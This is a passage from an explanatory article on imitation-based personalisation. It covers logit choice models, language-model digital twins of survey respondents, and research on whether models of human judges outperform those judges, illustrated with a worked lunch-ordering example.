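# Limits of imitation-based personalisation: can a model that reproduces a person's past choices recommend better options?

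## How a model learns to reproduce a person's choices

Imitation-based personalisation fits a model to a person's past choices, then uses it to recommend options to that person or to decide for them. Online shops, streaming services and delivery apps routinely recommend this way. Language-model agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions, increasingly make the purchase too. In *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*, Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026) point out that these agents never directly observe what a user wants and instead work from proxies: past behaviour, the wording of a request and demographic details.

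An imitation model is trained to predict what a particular person would choose. It learns from a choice record, a stored list of the person's past decisions or verdicts, along with the options available each time if those were recorded. It is much less obvious whether the model can also recommend something better than what the person would have chosen.

Suppose a delivery app has logged 200 lunch orders from Nadia, an office worker. For each order, the app stored the dish she bought, the other dishes on the screen, and each dish's price and healthiness score from 0 to 10. Today two dishes can reach her office in time: a burger that costs $8 and scores 3 for healthiness, and a salad that costs $12 and scores 8. The app must list one of them first.

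### From a record to a probability

The standard way to fit such a record comes from economics. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), a background paper for that year's economics prize, lists what the analyst needs for each decision: some attributes of the person, the alternatives on offer, and the one the person chose. Of these, the alternatives on offer are the most likely to be missing from a log. If the app knew only that Nadia had bought 120 burgers, it could not tell whether she had passed over 120 salads or never seen one.

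The analyst then gives each option a utility, a number standing for how good the option is for the person, and computes it from the option's features. Suppose the fit for Nadia comes out as

u = 2.7 + 0.1 × healthiness − 0.25 × price

so that one extra point of healthiness is worth 40 cents to her. The burger gets a utility of 1.0 and the salad 0.5. (The 2.7 only makes the numbers convenient. It raises every dish equally and drops out of what follows.) The logit choice model turns these utilities into chances:

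P(i) = exp(b·u_i) / sum over j of exp(b·u_j)

P(i) is the probability that Nadia picks option i, and the sum includes every option on offer. With b = 1, the burger contributes exp(1.0) = 2.72 and the salad exp(0.5) = 1.65, so the burger's probability is 2.72 / 4.37, or about 62%.

The number b sets how closely choices follow utility. At b = 0, utility makes no difference and each dish has a 50% chance of being chosen. At b = 4, the burger's chance rises to 88%, and as b grows without limit, the chance of choosing the dish with the higher utility approaches 100%. The EPFL Transport and Mobility Laboratory's *Multinomial logit* lecture slides note that choices alone do not determine b. It enters the formula only multiplied by utility, so doubling every weight and halving b leaves the probabilities unchanged. The slides therefore set b to 1, which means that utilities are measured in units of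 noise. On that scale, a gap of 0.5 is a mild preference, with odds of about five to three.

The source of the noise matters a good deal for recommendation. Psychologists such as R. Duncan Luce treated choice as inherently probabilistic, so Nadia might choose differently in identical situations. Daniel McFadden treated the choice as determined and the analyst as lacking information. If Nadia orders a salad on a day when she would usually order a burger, the difference may be random on Luce's view, while on McFadden's she had a reason that the app did not log, perhaps a long meeting at two o'clock. Her 200 orders are consistent with both explanations.

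Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the recorded orders most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. For each order, the program takes the logarithm of the probability that the current weights assign to the dish Nadia bought, then adds up these logarithms. A burger order on a day like today adds −0.47 to the total and a salad order adds −0.97. The program adjusts the weights on price and healthiness until the total is as high as possible. Two weights are easy to estimate from 200 orders, but fifty would not be, so analysts in that case pool data from many people. The mixed logit, which *Logic-Logit* (2026) describes alongside the basic model, treats each person's weights as a draw from a population-wide distribution, so other customers' orders can inform Nadia's estimates where her own orders are few.

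The formula also has a well-known flaw. The ratio between two options' probabilities stays the same whatever other options are available. Suppose a second restaurant starts selling an identical burger. The model now gives each burger 38% and cuts the salad from 38% to 23%, although a second identical burger gives Nadia little reason to eat less salad. The economist Gerard Debreu raised this objection in 1960, and McFadden's later models relax the restriction by allowing for dependence between similar options.

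To turn predictions into a recommendation, the system sorts the options by probability and shows the top one. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al., 2023) explains that social media feeds work this way too. The platform uses the posts a user has interacted with to build a predictor of future interaction, then ranks new posts by its output. Always showing the likeliest option makes the recommendations more regular than the person's own choices. If Nadia faced today's menu on 200 days, the model would predict roughly 125 burgers and 75 salads, but an app that always puts the likelier dish first would recommend the burger all 200 times. That helps her if the 75 salads were slips, but not if she chose them for days with long meetings.

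### Choices, utilities and outcomes

A developer could train Nadia's app on her choices, on the utility thought to lie behind them, or on what happened after lunch.

A model can be trained on a person's choices without a theory of why they made them. *A Statistical Framework for Learning Preferences from the Past* (Sadhukhan, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with two options and no features, with food delivery among its intended uses. The model assumes only that an option's chance of being chosen next never falls as its share of past choices grows, where a large order can count for more than a small one. The framework estimates the shape of that relationship from many users' sequences of choices. Such a model would predict that Nadia will order burgers because she has ordered them before, and would not use price or healthiness.

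Training on utility uses the same orders but treats u as the thing of interest. In the plain logit model the arithmetic is identical, but the weights are now read as a description of what is good for Nadia rather than just a device for predicting her choices. That is a large extra assumption, and accurate prediction does not justify it. McFadden's best-known forecast was accurate even though parts of its account of travellers' tastes were wrong. In Access Magazine, he recalls using these models to predict ridership on BART, the rail system then under construction around San Francisco. The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of work trips. McFadden's team predicted 6.3%, and the figure in 1975 was 6.2%. Yet he says the team was, to some extent, "right for the wrong reasons", because it had overestimated both people's willingness to walk to public transport and their use of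 buses once the trains were running.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give a starker example of a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's choices very well and still miss what they value. They propose modelling how false beliefs and temptation affect the relationship between utility and choice, then inferring the utility from the person's choices. However, several combinations of beliefs, temptation and utility often explain a small number of choices equally well.

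An outcome model predicts how an option turns out, whether or not the person would choose it. Nadia's app might ask for a rating an hour after each meal, or read a glucose sensor, and learn to predict the result. Kleinberg et al. illustrate the difference between predicting outcomes and predicting human judgments with programs that read X-rays. The biological facts are rarely available, and developers nearly always train these programs on radiologists' verdicts. The programs therefore also learn the mistakes radiologists make when tired, and errors may be as much as 25% more common at the end of a shift than at the beginning. A model trained on confirmed disease would avoid copying the effects of fatigue. However, somebody has to decide which outcome counts and collect data on it, and Nadia's 200 orders contain no outcomes. Developers can also write the goal directly into the ranking instead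 of training a model to predict outcomes. *An Explanation Interface for Healthy Food Recommendations in a Real-Life Workplace Deployment* describes a recommender for company restaurants in which nutritional fit makes up 65% of a dish's score.

### Imitation in current systems

According to *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026), modern recommender systems optimise how accurately they predict clicks, views and engagement, on the assumption that behaviour is a useful proxy for what people want.

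The Brazilian delivery platform iFood runs an app similar to Nadia's. *Personalized Recommendation of Dish and Restaurant Collections on iFood* (Granado, Oliveira and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that scores themed collections ("Japanese Food", "Free Delivery") using features of the collection, its similarity to the user's earlier orders, and the context, such as which meal it is. The model learns from pairs of collections shown on the same page, one that the user bought from and one that the user did not. Training on purchases worked better than training on clicks. Because a collection's position on the screen affects whether people choose it, the team also showed randomly drawn collections in 0.5% of recommendations and trained later versions on the resulting data. They judged each version by how many more people placed an order, which does not measure whether people enjoyed their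 food.

Language models can learn to imitate a person through fine-tuning, which is further training on new data. *Large Behavior Model* (Modecrua, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn, 2026) trained a language model on the purchases of 1,500 retail customers, converted to text. When the model makes a prediction, its prompt also includes a profile of the customer, with traits such as price sensitivity, favourite categories and appetite for promotions. The team also tried adapters (small sets of extra weights) for individual customers. These could beat adapters shared across a customer segment when the customer had a long history, typically 80 to 300 examples, but they didn't help customers with sparse records, and the team settled on segment adapters. Nadia's 200 orders would probably have been enough for an individual adapter.

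A lighter method leaves the language model unchanged and puts the person's history in the prompt. *MARS* (Tian and Wang, 2026) does this for delivery orders in Stockholm and Singapore. The model receives a customer's past orders, the time and place, and evidence from similar customers, then names likely cuisines before ranking restaurants. The system was tested only on repeat orders, which made up 56.5% of the Stockholm data and 42.3% of the Singapore data, so a restaurant new to the customer could never be the right answer. In *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026), the model simulates a study participant rating a new message, and one prompt includes the instruction to "stay faithful to past ratings".

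Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, note that explicit statements of preference are often highly informative but scarce, so developers rely on behaviour instead. There is also evidence that people describe their preferences poorly. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 people make 13 choices between lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. On average, a language model predicted 74% of each person's later choices from the 13 choices and 71% from the written instructions. Two past choices were enough to match the instructions. The gap is small, and accuracy was again measured against what people went on to choose, so the result favours past choices for predicting behaviour but doesn't show whether that behaviour was wise.

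### Three standards for one lunch

A better option, in what follows, is one that beats the person's likely choice by a stated standard. The standard has to be stated because the plausible ones disagree, and they can do so over a single lunch. Add a rice bowl to Nadia's menu:

| Dish | Price | Healthiness | Fitted utility | Predicted chance | Comes first by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Burger | $8 | 3 | 1.0 | 43% | Nadia's own standard, applied consistently |
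| Rice bowl | $10 | 5 | 0.7 | 32% | endorsement |
| Salad | $12 | 8 | 0.5 | 26% | a measured outcome (blood glucose) |

Today the salad is at the top of the screen, and Nadia, distracted by a phone call, is about to tap it. Her own standard is the consistent trade-off between price and healthiness in her 200 orders, setting aside day-to-day variation. If the fitted weights capture that trade-off, the burger is the better option, and the app would help her by recommending it.

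Suppose she wears a glucose sensor and her blood sugar rises least after the salad. By that measure, the salad she is about to order is already the best option on the menu, and nudging her towards the burger does harm.

The option Nadia would endorse is the one she would choose after carefully considering the relevant information. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used* (2024) describes a similar idea, "considered preferences", as the choices people would make with adequate information, a richer set of options and sufficient self-control. *Recommended Selves* (2026) instead emphasises desires about one's own desires, while *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (2025), by Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues, emphasises "reflective equilibrium". Suppose Nadia reviews her past orders and the sensor readings, and decides that her lunches should be healthier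 and that no weekday lunch is worth $12. Together, these judgements favour the rice bowl, which is neither her habitual choice nor the one the sensor readings would favour.

An imitation model trained on the 200 orders would still put the burger first, since the burger is the likeliest order.

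## How closely current models reproduce an individual

The largest tests of how well a model can copy a person use survey answers rather than everyday choices such as lunch, because researchers can ask thousands of people the same question and then ask them again two weeks later. Researchers call these models digital twins. Each is usually a language model prompted with one person's earlier answers and instructed to answer new questions as that person would.

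### Accuracy and test-retest consistency

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,058 people in the United States in four waves, which took each person about two and a half hours in total. The first three waves contained 500 questions. Most covered demographics, personality, cognitive ability and economic preferences, and 88 came from 16 classic experiments on biases in judgement and a study of whether people would buy each of 40 products at the price shown. The team gave a language model (GPT-4.1-mini) each person's other answers and had it predict these 88.

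The twins' average accuracy was 71.72%, on a measure that gives partial credit. On a yes-or-no question, a match scores 1 and a miss scores 0, but on a scale the score falls with the distance between the two answers. If the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answered 6 scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. Partial credit makes it easy to get a respectable score, and answers drawn at random got 59.17%.

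People don't score 100% at predicting themselves either. In the fourth wave, the team asked the 88 questions again, and people's new answers matched their old ones with an accuracy of 81.72%. This is their test-retest consistency: how often a person gives the same answer when asked the same question again later (here with partial credit for near misses). It seems unfair to blame a twin for missing an answer that the person would not have repeated, so researchers divide the twin's accuracy by the person's consistency:

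71.72 / 81.72 = 0.88

By this measure, the twins did about 88% as well as the participants did at matching their own earlier answers.

The twins' result is much less impressive when measured against random guessing. Random answers scored 59.17%, which is 22.55 points below self-consistency. The twins closed 12.55 points of that gap, or 56%.

Test-retest consistency isn't a strict ceiling on prediction accuracy. Suppose Nadia's orders vary at random and she picks the burger over the salad 62% of the time. Two orders from the same menu will match only 53% of the time (0.62² + 0.38²), but an app that always predicts the burger will be right 62% of the time. Dividing the app's accuracy by Nadia's consistency gives 117%. A ratio of 88% therefore doesn't mean that the twins captured 88% of what was predictable about a person, let alone that they could recommend well.

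Interviews are another way to build a twin. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) describes agents based on a representative sample of 1,052 Americans. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) summarise the method and results in *Synthetic Personalities*. An AI interviewer questioned each person for two hours, and the language model received the transcript of about 6,500 words. On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the agents predicted people's answers 83% as accurately as people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. This rose to 86% when the model also had survey answers. Agents that knew only a person's demographics reached 74%, so most of the accuracy did not depend on the interview. The agents did worse, at 66%, on economic games, which test how people behave with money rather than what they say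 about themselves.

### Shared answers and individual departures

The most demanding test so far went back to the Twin-2K-500 participants with new material. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran 19 studies with 1,784 of them, covering 164 outcomes such as willingness to share a news article or apply for a job. The team registered the outcomes and the basic measures of performance in advance. Each twin, built on GPT-4.1, had about 128,000 characters of its person's earlier answers in the prompt. The team compared these twins with versions that knew less:

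| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Correlation here measures whether people who gave higher answers to a question also had digital twins that gave higher answers. It is 1 if the two sets of answers line up perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. The 500 answers raised accuracy by only 1.4 points over a model given no information about the person, and did not detectably raise it over a model given 14 demographic facts. They improved correlation more, but a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people.

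A model can score well on accuracy but poorly on correlation by giving everyone the typical answer. Peng and colleagues give the example of two demographically similar people who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model that knows only their demographics might predict 3 for both, missing each by one point. A model with their full histories might predict 3 and 5, which is no more accurate but puts the two people in the right order.

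The correlation reported in the interview study was much higher, but it was calculated across questions for each person, so a model can score well by predicting preferences that nearly everyone shares. A food app could do this by predicting that Nadia prefers a hot burger to a cold one, which is true of most customers and reveals little about her own tastes.

The twins in the mega-study stayed close to the typical answer, and their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answers were closer to the impersonal model's (a difference of 0.175 on a scale from 0 to 1) than to those of the person it was supposed to copy (0.252).

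The generic model also has its own tendencies. One question in Twin-2K-500 asked people whether they would take a vaccine with a 5% chance of killing them, to protect against a flu that kills 10% of those who catch it. About 45% of people refused the vaccine, but only 4% of their twins did.

Changing the underlying model didn't help much. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini models, including Gemini 3 Pro, but the highest average correlation from any set-up was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 with its randomness set to zero. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 12 behavioural studies from the Twin-2K-500 data and also found that twins could reproduce an average effect while providing little information about which people differed from the average. They point out that the averages would still look right if the simulated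 answers were shuffled at random among the participants.

Kinzinger and Hartmann got considerably better results from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey. They built twins of 500 people from up to 766 answers each and tested them on 183 other answers. One open-weight model had the best accuracy, 78.8%, and another had the best correlation, 0.590. In one set-up, adding personal information raised accuracy from about 65% to 76.2%.

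The most likely reason for the gap is the type of question asked. The German test questions came from the same survey as the questions in the prompt, and many were about work, housing or migration. Under 4% were about attitudes, values or personality. A person's other answers about work are far more useful for predicting an unseen fact about their job than for predicting whether they would share a particular news article.

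People who are unusual are also harder to copy. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) had four language models fill in a personality questionnaire for users based on their social-media posts. The models did better for people who scored near the middle of a trait than for those at the extremes, and reading the posts didn't consistently improve their answers.

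*PersonaJudge* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem using verdicts instead of survey answers. Its 32 trained evaluators compared pairs of chatbot responses, some for helpfulness and some for harmlessness, and either picked one or declared themselves neutral. The researchers then showed language models between one and eight of an evaluator's past verdicts, in some conditions with the evaluator's spoken reasons, and had the models predict 60 others. On average, adding these examples raised the models' accuracy from 45.2% to 48.0% for harmlessness and from 49.6% to 51.0% for helpfulness. The best set-up the researchers recommend used eight examples with reasons and reached 58.1% for harmlessness and 55.8% for helpfulness.

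Examples from the evaluator being predicted worked better than examples from other evaluators, by about three points for harmlessness and four for helpfulness. But the method was not statistically significantly better than always guessing that evaluator's most common label.

The most revealing cases are those where an evaluator disagreed with the majority, which made up 20% of the harmlessness verdicts and 23% of the helpfulness verdicts. A predictor that always gave the majority verdict would be right nearly 80% of the time but wrong in all of these cases. *PersonaJudge* got 37% and 36% of them right, respectively, compared with the 33% expected from guessing at random among the three possible labels. The models in this study, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are no longer the strongest available, and newer ones may do better. The comparison with the most common label would be worth repeating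 for any of them.

### Real trades and a single inbox

Personal history helps much more when it records the same kind of decision as the one being predicted. *BehaviorBench* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed the trades of 2,000 accounts from the public records of Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade shares in the outcomes of future events. The two tasks were to predict which side of a bet an account would finally hold (141,445 cases) and whether a particular trade was a purchase or a sale (about 1.5 million cases).

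Without any history, accuracy was 53% on both tasks, close to chance. With history, GPT-5.4 had the best results, correctly predicting 73.2% of final positions when given a written profile of the trader and 75.4% of trade directions when given a list of the trader's recent activity. These gains of at least 20 points are much larger than the 1.4-point gain in the twin mega-study. One reason is that there is no typical answer to fall back on. A model may be able to predict what most Americans think about online privacy, but it has little basis for predicting which side of a bet a stranger took.

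Some of that gain may come from simple habits rather than from an understanding of the trader. An account that nearly always buys is easy to predict once a model has seen its history, and a comparison with a model that hasn't seen it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from such habits. Ministral 3 14B, one of the smaller models, did worse than the baseline, predicting only 48% of trade directions from recent history. There is also no test-retest figure to compare these results with, because a trader never faces the same trade twice in identical circumstances.

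Lucca (2026), in *Train After You Measure*, used one person's labelled email to fine-tune two small decision models, which are language models built to choose from a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. The owner of the inbox had labelled 722 messages in Italian and English by type, urgency, and whether each one needed a reply, needed action within 48 hours, or was noise. Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *General Decision Models*, found that the leading decision model comes close to strong language models at predicting individual survey answers, at a much lower cost, but is weaker at working out a user's interests.

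The comparison model was a logistic regression on the words and letter sequences in each message, a much simpler method and a close relative of the logit choice model. Before any fine-tuning, Lucca set aside 135 emails for testing and registered a prediction that the larger decision model would win on message type by at least three percentage points at every training size from 300 labels upwards. The prediction failed because the larger model led by only 2.6 points with 400 labels. With all 587 training labels, it led by 3.3 points, at 76.7% against 73.3%.

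The miss means little, since one test email is worth 0.74 points and the uncertainty around the regression's score spans about 15 points. The three yes-or-no questions matter more for an email assistant, because the answers determine what it does. The regression scored higher on these at every training size. With all the labels, it averaged 93.1%, against 89.9% for the larger decision model, and it took under a millisecond per question, while the decision model took 1.7 seconds. The decision model's clearest advantage was on uncommon types of message. The regression identified none of the offer or spam emails, although the test contained only three of them.

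Before it was trained on the owner's labels, the larger decision model classified 53.3% of messages by type correctly, worse than always guessing the most common type (58.5%). Training on a few hundred examples of the owner's decisions added more than 20 percentage points, but a sophisticated model gained little more from them than a simple one did. The owner labelled the emails while reviewing a model's suggestions, so some of the labels may reflect those suggestions rather than independent judgement.

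### People who change their own verdicts

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested whether people are more consistent about grave matters than about surveys or email. They asked participants which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants made 60 such comparisons per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The researchers repeated six of the comparisons, changing the order of the patients and their details each time.

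In the larger of the two studies, 52 people completed enough comparisons to be included. They gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on the three repeated comparisons where nearly everyone agreed, but between 86% and 88% of the time on three contested ones. One contested comparison was between a patient who would gain 20 years of life and one who would gain 10 but had waited longer and had an elderly dependent. Only five of the 52 people never changed their answer on any of the six comparisons.

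Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this. On the contested comparisons, people took longer when they departed from their usual answer than when they gave it. As the logit choice model predicts, their answers were also less stable when the weights fitted to their other choices gave the two patients similar utilities.

Boerstler and colleagues also checked how much a model depends on the day of its training data. They fitted a separate logistic regression to each of a person's sessions and compared the predictions over every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on 83% of pairs on average, while models of two different people agreed on 78%. Some of the disagreement comes simply from fitting a model to 60 answers. When the researchers replaced the participant with a fixed rule that never wavered, models fitted to different sessions still agreed on only 89% of pairs.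 That leaves roughly six points for actual inconsistency in the person, about as much as the difference between one person and another in this comparison. (The models of different people used all their sessions, so they were less noisy and the comparison is only a rough one.)

A larger follow-up, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), examined how instability affects the accuracy of a model of someone's choices. It analysed 404 people who completed between three and five sessions. People departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time on average, depending on the comparison. The team then trained a small neural network on each person's choices. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and fitted models were both unstable than for people who were stable in both respects. When the researchers trained models of the unstable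 group on one session and tested them on later ones, errors rose significantly with the number of questions since training in three of four cases.

When a person's choices are inconsistent, the developer's best response depends on the cause. If the variation is random error, no model can predict each individual answer, and the best prediction is whatever the person usually says. A model that predicts the usual answer will be more consistent than the person, which may be an improvement. If the person has changed their mind, the usual answer is out of date, and adding more old data makes the model better at reproducing a view the person no longer holds. The developer should then give recent choices more weight.

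Choices alone often can't distinguish these cases. Keswani and colleagues found that many of the participants with stable answers relied on fewer of the patients' features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case the later answers are the ones to copy, or they may just as easily have grown tired and started taking shortcuts, in which case the earlier answers are better. Similarly, if Nadia's last 50 orders track price more closely than her first 150, the app has to choose which orders to copy without being able to determine from them whether she is on a budget or has just stopped reading the menu.

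## When a copy decides better than the person it copies

If the orders that break Nadia's usual pattern are slips, an app that follows the pattern every time will choose better than she does. Psychologists have studied this possibility since the 1960s, mostly in people who make predictions for a living, such as clinicians and loan officers. In a method called judgmental bootstrapping, they fit a simple model to the judgments of one person, known as the "judge", and then use the model in that person's place. The model is fitted without any data on how the cases turned out, yet it often predicts the outcomes better than the judge does.

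Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, explains how a copy can decide better than the person it copies, using the example of a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who estimates from a phone call how likely each caller is to attempt suicide. The psychologist only occasionally learns what happened to a caller, so there are too few outcomes to train a model to predict them directly. Tiredness, boredom and distraction also lead the psychologist to make different estimates from the same information. This variation is unrelated to the caller's risk, so it can only make the estimates less accurate. A model trained on the psychologist's estimates removes this variation because it always gives the same answer to the same information.

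To build one, a researcher collects the psychologist's verdicts on many cases and describes each case with numbers, such as the caller's number of previous suicide attempts. Linear regression then finds the weights on these numbers that best reproduce the verdicts. The result is a weighted sum, much like the formula for Nadia's utility.

### The lens model equation

A weighted sum also throws away anything the judge noticed that the features leave out, so the model doesn't always win. The lens model equation shows how the gain and the loss trade off:

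r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²)

Suppose Nadia guesses before each lunch how alert she will feel at three o'clock, and later records how alert she was. A researcher fits two regressions to the same features of the meals, such as healthiness and portion size. One predicts her guesses and the other predicts her actual alertness. Every term in the equation is then a correlation:

- r_a is Nadia's accuracy, the correlation between her guesses and her actual alertness.
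- R_e is how predictable the outcome is: the correlation between her actual alertness and the predictions of the regression fitted to it. (The e stands for environment.)
- R_s is how predictable Nadia is: the correlation between her guesses and the predictions of the regression fitted to them. (The s stands for subject.)
- G is how well her weights match the right ones: the correlation between the two regressions' predictions.
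- C is what she gets right beyond the features: the correlation between the two regressions' errors. If she guesses higher than usual after a good night's sleep, and does turn out to be more alert than the meal alone would predict, C is positive.

Replacing Nadia with the model of her guesses sets R_s to 1. The second term disappears, and the model's accuracy is simply G·R_e.

If G = 0.8, R_e = 0.6 and R_s = 0.7, the model's accuracy is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, whatever the value of C. Nadia's first term is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.336, and the two square roots are 0.8 and 0.714, so her accuracy is 0.336 + 0.571·C. Her accuracy is lower than the model's when C is 0.1 (about 0.39) and higher when C is 0.4 (about 0.56). The two are equal when C is about 0.25.

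R_s can be low even when the judge is consistent. Nadia might follow a steady rule, such as avoiding large portions only before long meetings. If no weighted sum can express that rule, the regression will predict her poorly. C measures whether the part of her judgement that the regression misses is worth keeping.

Alertness is a measured outcome in this example, but the calculation changes if the standard is Nadia's own, applied consistently. If price and healthiness are all that matter to her, and the fitted weights are right, then G and R_e are both 1. The model scores 1 and Nadia scores R_s, so she can't beat it. But if she also has good reasons that the app doesn't log, R_e falls below 1 and C may be large. Whether the app should overrule her unusual orders therefore depends largely on whether they are random, as Luce would say, or reflect information the app lacks, as McFadden would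 say.

### Clinicians and models of clinicians

Goldberg tested the idea on 29 clinical psychologists who had each rated the profiles of 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic. Each profile consisted of 11 scores from a personality questionnaire, the MMPI. The outcome was the patient's diagnosis, either psychotic or neurotic. The diagnoses were also human judgments, but they drew on more information than the questionnaire.

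| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the diagnosis |
| --- | --- |
| Best regression fitted to the diagnoses | 0.46 |
| Most accurate model of a clinician | 0.43 |
| Most accurate clinician | 0.39 |
| Average of all 29 clinicians' ratings | 0.35 |
| Model of that average | 0.33 |
| Typical model of a clinician | 0.31 |
| Typical clinician | 0.28 |

Twenty-five of the 29 models were more accurate than the clinicians they copied. The typical gain was only 0.03, but it required no diagnoses. When Goldberg fitted the models to about 86 profiles and tested them on the other 775, the models were more accurate than the clinicians in 72% of the comparisons.

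The lens model equation explains the result. For the typical clinician, G was 0.68, R_e was 0.46, R_s was 0.77 and C was just 0.08. The clinicians believed that diagnosis depended on complicated combinations of scores, but the low C shows that whatever they saw in those combinations added little. In one of the seven groups of patients, however, the typical clinician did better than the typical model, scoring 0.20 against 0.13.

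Averaging the 29 clinicians' ratings worked better than modelling a typical clinician, and a model of the average did slightly worse than the average itself. Random errors, such as those caused by tiredness, tend to cancel out across clinicians, so the average was already much more consistent, with an R_s of 0.89. Modelling it therefore removed little random error, but still lost the small amount of useful judgement that a weighted sum doesn't capture.

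### Weights chosen at random

Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), casts doubt on the natural reading of Goldberg's result, that the model extracts the judge's expertise and applies it without lapses. An improper linear model is a weighted sum whose weights are not the best ones for predicting the outcome. A model of a judge is improper because its weights come from the judge's verdicts. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan compared models of judges with weighted sums that did not use the judges' weights. They put all the features on a common scale, made sure each one counted in the right direction, and either drew the sizes of the weights at random or made them equal.

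| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's clinicians) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Graduate students' grades, predicted by students in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| The same grades, predicted by students in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
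| Values that experimenters assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

The models of the judges beat the judges in every task, but random weights did about as well as those models on average, and equal weights beat the models every time. This is because weighted sums of the same features tend to correlate as long as the weights have the right signs. Even if X and Y are unrelated, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80.

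The experts mainly contributed knowledge of which features matter and in which direction. Dawes describes a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. The doctors' overall ratings of severity didn't predict how long the patients lived, but a regression on the individual features they had noted on each slide did. Dawes concludes that the skill lies in picking the right features, which then only need to be added together.

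An app could improve on Nadia's guesses about her afternoon alertness by adding up healthiness and portion size consistently, even with weights that have nothing to do with her. An improvement in a measured outcome therefore isn't evidence that the model has captured her tastes. But the sizes of the weights matter a great deal if the standard is her own trade-off between price and healthiness. With random weights, a point of healthiness might count as much as $3 when it is worth 40 cents to her.

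Dawes knew of one published exception, which shows that these comparisons can depend heavily on how researchers encode the features. Robert Libby asked 43 loan officers to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years, based on five financial ratios. The officers were right 74% of the time and the models of them 72%, and 77% of the officers beat their own models. Goldberg then reanalysed the data after rescaling the ratios, several of which had very lopsided distributions, and found that 72% of the models beat their officers. A single ratio, assets to liabilities, classified 80% of the firms correctly, which was better than either the officers or their models.

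### The size of the advantage across many tasks

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined the results of 259 judgement tasks from 78 papers. The judges' average accuracy was 0.55 and their models' was 0.64. The models' advantage was 0.11 for novices, 0.05 for people with some training and only 0.01 for experts. The advantage was smaller for experts partly because the weighted sum missed much more of what was in their judgements. C, which measures what the weighted sum missed, averaged 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices. These figures may overstate the models' accuracy, since they come from the lens model equation rather than from trials on new cases.

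The model's advantage was larger when the features predicted the outcome well and when the judge was inconsistent. After adjusting for other differences between tasks, it was smaller when judges had to work out the features for themselves and when they could learn from practice. This is discouraging for a lunch app, because Nadia has long experience of her own tastes, sees things on the menu that the app may not record, and finds out how every lunch tastes. It is much easier for a model to outperform a novice who reads numbers from a researcher's sheet.

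In *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016) left out studies in which judges received feedback, because people making real decisions seldom get it. Across 35 studies and 52 tasks, the models' average advantage was 0.07. It was 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts. The confidence interval for experts ran from −0.07 to 0.10, so the data are compatible with no advantage. They counted 42 tasks in which the models did better, although several of these differences round to zero.

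In the exceptions, people matched or beat the models that copied them. Clinicians who estimated people's IQs from inkblot tests beat their models by 0.14 and 0.17, and students doing the same task beat theirs by 0.19. Managers predicting which life-insurance salespeople would succeed beat their models by 0.08. In four weather-forecasting tasks, the forecasters and their models did equally well. The models' largest advantage was 0.73, over eight students who predicted other students' attitudes from interviews.

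Kaufmann and Wittmann also corrected for measurement error and similar problems on a smaller set of 44 tasks. This raised their overall estimate of the models' advantage from 0.07 to 0.23. In that set, the advantage was larger for experts than for novices, both before correction (0.13 against 0.02) and after (0.22 against 0.17). So consistency usually helps a little, but it remains unclear whether experts gain less from it than novices.

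### Bail decisions in New York

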